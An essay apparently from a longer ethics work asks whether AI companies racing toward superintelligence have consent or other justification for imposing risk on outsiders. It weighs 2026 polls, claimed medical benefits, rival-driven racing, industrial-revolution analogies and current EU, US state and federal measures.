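In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything), published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A year later the warnings were more prominent, and the results were similar. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October that over half of American voters in a new study opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

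Poll answers about AI risk depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A few weeks later, ABC, *Post* and Ipsos pollsters asked more than 2,500 people to rate the risk of each item on a list of possible consequences, and only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Both figures could be accurate, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire.

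CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast". About eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If these answers counted as consent, that consent would depend on conditions that the companies have yet to meet.

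Poll answers are not consent. Someone who answers a pollster's questions doesn't mean to give a company permission to do anything, and nobody has told him that a company might rely on his answer. Even if 90 per cent of American adults had told Ipsos they were happy for frontier AI development to continue at full speed, more than 25 million would not have said so, and the majority has no power to waive those people's claims. A poll of Americans also wouldn't show whether Nigerians agreed.

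If a majority in a survey can't give the companies permission, it can't withdraw permission either, so people who cite polls as if the public had voted against AI are also claiming too much.

Polls are more useful against claims about what people silently accept. Davis reads Locke's tacit consent as a presumption that can be rebutted, and people who keep telling pollsters that AI is moving too fast have rebutted it about as well as they can without an election. Polls also make it difficult to appeal to hypothetical consent, the claim that ordinary people would agree to the present arrangements if asked, because pollsters have asked them.

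### Cures, and who would live to enjoy them

Without consent, the developers have to rely on another account, and the prospect of shared benefits is the most attractive. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an older statement of the company's aims, admits that systems generally smarter than humans would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", but argues that the upside is so great that stopping development is neither possible nor desirable.

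Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes the case in more personal terms. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, outsiders have a great deal to gain, including people who have never used a computer. A sick person would then have at least as good a reason to put up with AI research as the villager whose bread arrives by lorry has to put up with lorries.

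Hansson's principle requires the system to work to each person's advantage, so we should consider people one at a time. Suppose rapid development has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody within ten years, and otherwise halves each person's chance of dying from other causes in that time.

| | Chance of dying within ten years, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A man of 80 | 60% | 37% |
| His granddaughter, aged 25 | 1% | about 10.5% |

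With AI, his chance of dying is 10 per cent, plus half of 60 per cent in the remaining nine cases out of ten, which comes to 37 per cent. On these assumptions he should welcome AI and she should dread it. Anyone whose chance of dying would otherwise be below about 18 per cent is worse off with AI, and that includes nearly everyone under 60 in a rich country.

Whether the benefits argument fails depends on what else AI would bring. If the granddaughter has about fifty years ahead of her, she loses almost five of them on average under the bargain. If survivors could expect AI medicine to give them more than five extra years of healthy life, she would gain slightly overall. Barnett, a writer on AI, thinks the benefits of developing AI faster outweigh the danger for people now alive. Nobody can check these figures, and modest changes to them reverse the answer.

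Besides, AI could be built more slowly. Amodei believes that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the cures justify building AI at the slower speed but not the extra danger of the faster one, which would only bring the same cures a year or two earlier. That is worth a lot to the man of 80, but his granddaughter has little reason to accept the danger, just as a factory's neighbours have little reason to accept pollution that a filter could have prevented.

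It also matters who benefits. A villager in a poor country may receive the cures late, or not at all, while the owners of the companies become immensely rich at once. In the ABC, *Post* and Ipsos poll, 65 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 54 per cent saw a high risk that it would increase inequality. Such an unequal outcome is closer to Ten Owners, where the gas only passed through the city, than the essays about cures suggest.

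Heath's version of the benefit account is even less useful to the developers. It permits Anthropic to take OpenAI's customers because the public gains from better and cheaper products. But a company that gets ahead by testing less shifts part of its costs onto outsiders, as the paprika makers did.

### Rivals who would build it anyway

Developers who accept most of this may still say they can't slow down alone. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A more general argument is that somebody is bound to build such systems because they are so useful. An essay in The Guardian calls this perhaps the most common reply to worries about extinction.

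The argument that someone else would do it anyway is worthless coming from a contract killer, but Anthropic has a stronger version. Its founders hoped to show that a company could build AI carefully and still make money, so that others would have to compete on safety. If the careful company closed, its customers would go to less careful ones. On this view, AI is like a cracked dam above a city, where doing nothing is also dangerous and somebody has to attempt the repair.

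But the picture supports less than the developers need. It gives a careful company a reason to stay in the industry, as the fairly clean factory had, but only while its presence really makes things safer, and it doesn't justify each new step that speeds up the race. In the case of the dam, the residents had a better claim to choose the repair than the engineers who hoped to win the contract.

The premise has also become weaker. The Indian Express reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman said he agreed and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct. Musk also backed Amodei. A company can no longer say that the others refuse to consider slowing down, though it can still say that it doesn't trust them to keep their word.

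Amodei points out that some of the agreements that would help are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law may treat an agreement to withhold products much like one to keep prices high. This is a serious excuse for a firm that can't safely stop on its own, but firms can ask lawmakers to change the law.

In June 2026 Amodei published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. Others have spent money to get a different kind of law. The political fund Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to set up, raised about $125 million in 2025 and opposes state laws that it considers burdensome. Its supporters say they want one national standard. If the result is no binding standard at all, they have as little excuse as the car makers who lobbied against catalytic converters.

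Competition with China is the hardest part of the argument. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting its access to advanced chips. Americans have reasons to care who develops advanced AI first. A nurse in Nairobi may well prefer that the Americans do, but the race adds to her danger whoever is ahead. If each side hurries because the other is hurrying, she has no more reason to accept the danger from either than a bystander has to accept a blow from a boxer who was trying to avoid one.

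Another answer, which Slashdot readers discussed in 2025, is that superintelligence is inevitable. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay in the magazine *Noema* which argues that people who accept its inevitability stop asking whether anyone should build it, and concede that a small group of technologists will determine the future. This criticism may not be quite fair, since some things are hard to prevent, but the companies predicting superintelligence are also the ones building it.

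### Nobody consented to the industrial revolution

The defence that most challenges the consent account is that no large change in human life has ever had everybody's consent. Barnett (2024) proposed legal freedoms for AI systems in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, and in the discussion that followed he asked whether society had consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution. He thinks collective consent to such changes makes little sense and that we should weigh their costs and benefits instead.

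Requiring consent from everyone a new technology affects would produce what Hansson calls a society of stalemates. The hand-loom weavers of Lancashire never agreed to the power loom, and if they could have vetoed it, their great-grandchildren would have been much poorer. Anyone who says AI development is wrong simply because some people haven't consented has to explain why building railways wasn't wrong for the same reason.

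Children who lost fingers in unguarded mill machines could justly complain about the owners, even though the country as a whole was growing richer. Parliament later required owners to fence the machines, and the Industrial Revolution continued. So the example shows that a change can go ahead without unanimous consent, which most people accept, but not that its promoters may impose whatever dangers they like.

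Barnett also argues that our ancestors made the trade with less insight than we have, and that in hindsight it wasn't a bad one. We can approve of the industrial revolution because people survived to look back on it. If an AI catastrophe killed everybody, nobody would be left to call it a bad trade, so the approval of survivors can't tell us much about the risk of extinction.

The decisions to build the mills were also made differently. Thousands of owners in many countries each built a factory, and no single factory could have killed more than the people inside it and perhaps those downstream. A town could see the results and change course. Only a handful of companies are building frontier AI, and their executives say in advance that it might endanger everyone. Barnett himself observes that only a small number of people are choosing whether to develop it, so in an important sense "we" are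 not making the trade.

Someone in the discussion asked him to imagine a hundred randomly chosen people who study AI with experts for several months and then decide how much risk to accept. He thought they would probably recommend continuing at about the present speed or slightly slower, with some more regulation. Judging by the polls of 2026, he may have underestimated how cautious they would be. He also doubted that their conclusion would change his mind, because a few months aren't enough to master such a complicated subject. The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research didn't master their subject either, but their advice led to safeguards that the scientists had not proposed and gave their neighbours a reason to regard the decision as their own.

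### What governments have allowed

Cambridge's council held hearings and passed an ordinance. The companies' best remaining argument is that elected governments also know about frontier AI and let it continue, so outsiders who live under those governments have had a say.

The answer depends on exactly what governments have done. If the boxing promoters put up their platform and the town council never discusses it, the promoters have broken no law, but they have no licence either. Most current law on frontier AI either leaves the work alone or imposes duties on the people doing it.

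| Measure | What it does | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act (2024) | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks and report grave incidents | The European Parliament and national governments, for about 450 million people |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027 | Require large developers to set out safety plans and report serious incidents | Two state legislatures, for about 59 million people |
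| White House accord (September 2026) | Records voluntary promises about internal controls and outside auditors | President Trump and six companies |
| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | Commits the two governments to talks and a channel for AI incidents | The governments of the United States and China |

The European Act comes closest to a licence. An elected legislature considered the dangers of very capable models and allowed them on the market under certain duties. A European who loses the argument has some reason to accept this, just as the man on the pavement has some reason to accept the council's seven-to-four vote. But no official has to approve a model before a company releases it. Under the Act's code of practice, developers write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and the European Commission supervises them. In the boxing case, this would mean letting the promoters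 decide how far back to put the platform and asking them to explain their choice.

American states require less. California's law makes large developers publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, which it defines partly by a threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. Publication helps journalists and voters and is a step towards informed agreement, but the law does not entitle a company to cause such harm.

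None of the measures takes away an outsider's claim, either. Britain's Civil Aviation Act expressly does so for ordinary flights, but neither the European Act nor the Californian one has a comparable clause requiring people to accept the danger of advanced AI.

At the federal level, authorisation is harder to find. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. That left companies freer, but Trump doesn't appear to have decided that the danger is worth accepting. The Pulse of NH reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and dismissing a risk is different from weighing it. A council that approved a boxing match because it believed boxers never fall wouldn't have weighed the risk of a fall either. Estlund holds that an authority can be wrong and still be owed obedience, but only if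 it makes a proper effort to get the decision right.

The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Trump described it as a "constitution" by which the companies would police themselves. Its promises may make everyone a little safer, but it is a weak source of permission, because the companies can't give themselves permission to endanger other people, and Congress, which represents the public, didn't vote on it.

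Americans can vote, and AI became an issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns. iDNES.cz mentions close races in Ohio and Michigan, and says that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. A White House spokeswoman replied that the president was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting American consumers. A supporter of the president could fairly say that winning the election gave him the authority to set this policy.

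Voters in a midterm election, though, choose a senator based on prices, immigration and a dozen other issues, with AI perhaps coming after those. Fortune reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage the technology. In *AGI and Democracy*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, at all. No ballot has put that question to voters. Until a legislature has debated it, the companies can claim at most that nobody in authority has stopped them.

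In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that governments should regulate AI cautiously, partly because laws can coerce people who doubt the risks and who may turn out to be right. This concern about legitimacy is fair, and it applies equally to people who doubt the benefits. A company that builds a dangerous system also imposes its own view of the risk on everyone who disagrees, without needing to be elected.

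Even a perfect vote in Washington would bind only Americans. The United States, China and the European Union together have a little over two billion people, and China's citizens can't hold their government to account in free elections. About six billion people live elsewhere. Locke let the members of a community decide for themselves because their decision left everyone outside as they were, but an AI catastrophe would also harm the nurse in Nairobi. The talks between Washington and Beijing could reduce her danger by slowing the AI race, which is a good reason to hold them, but neither government represents her.
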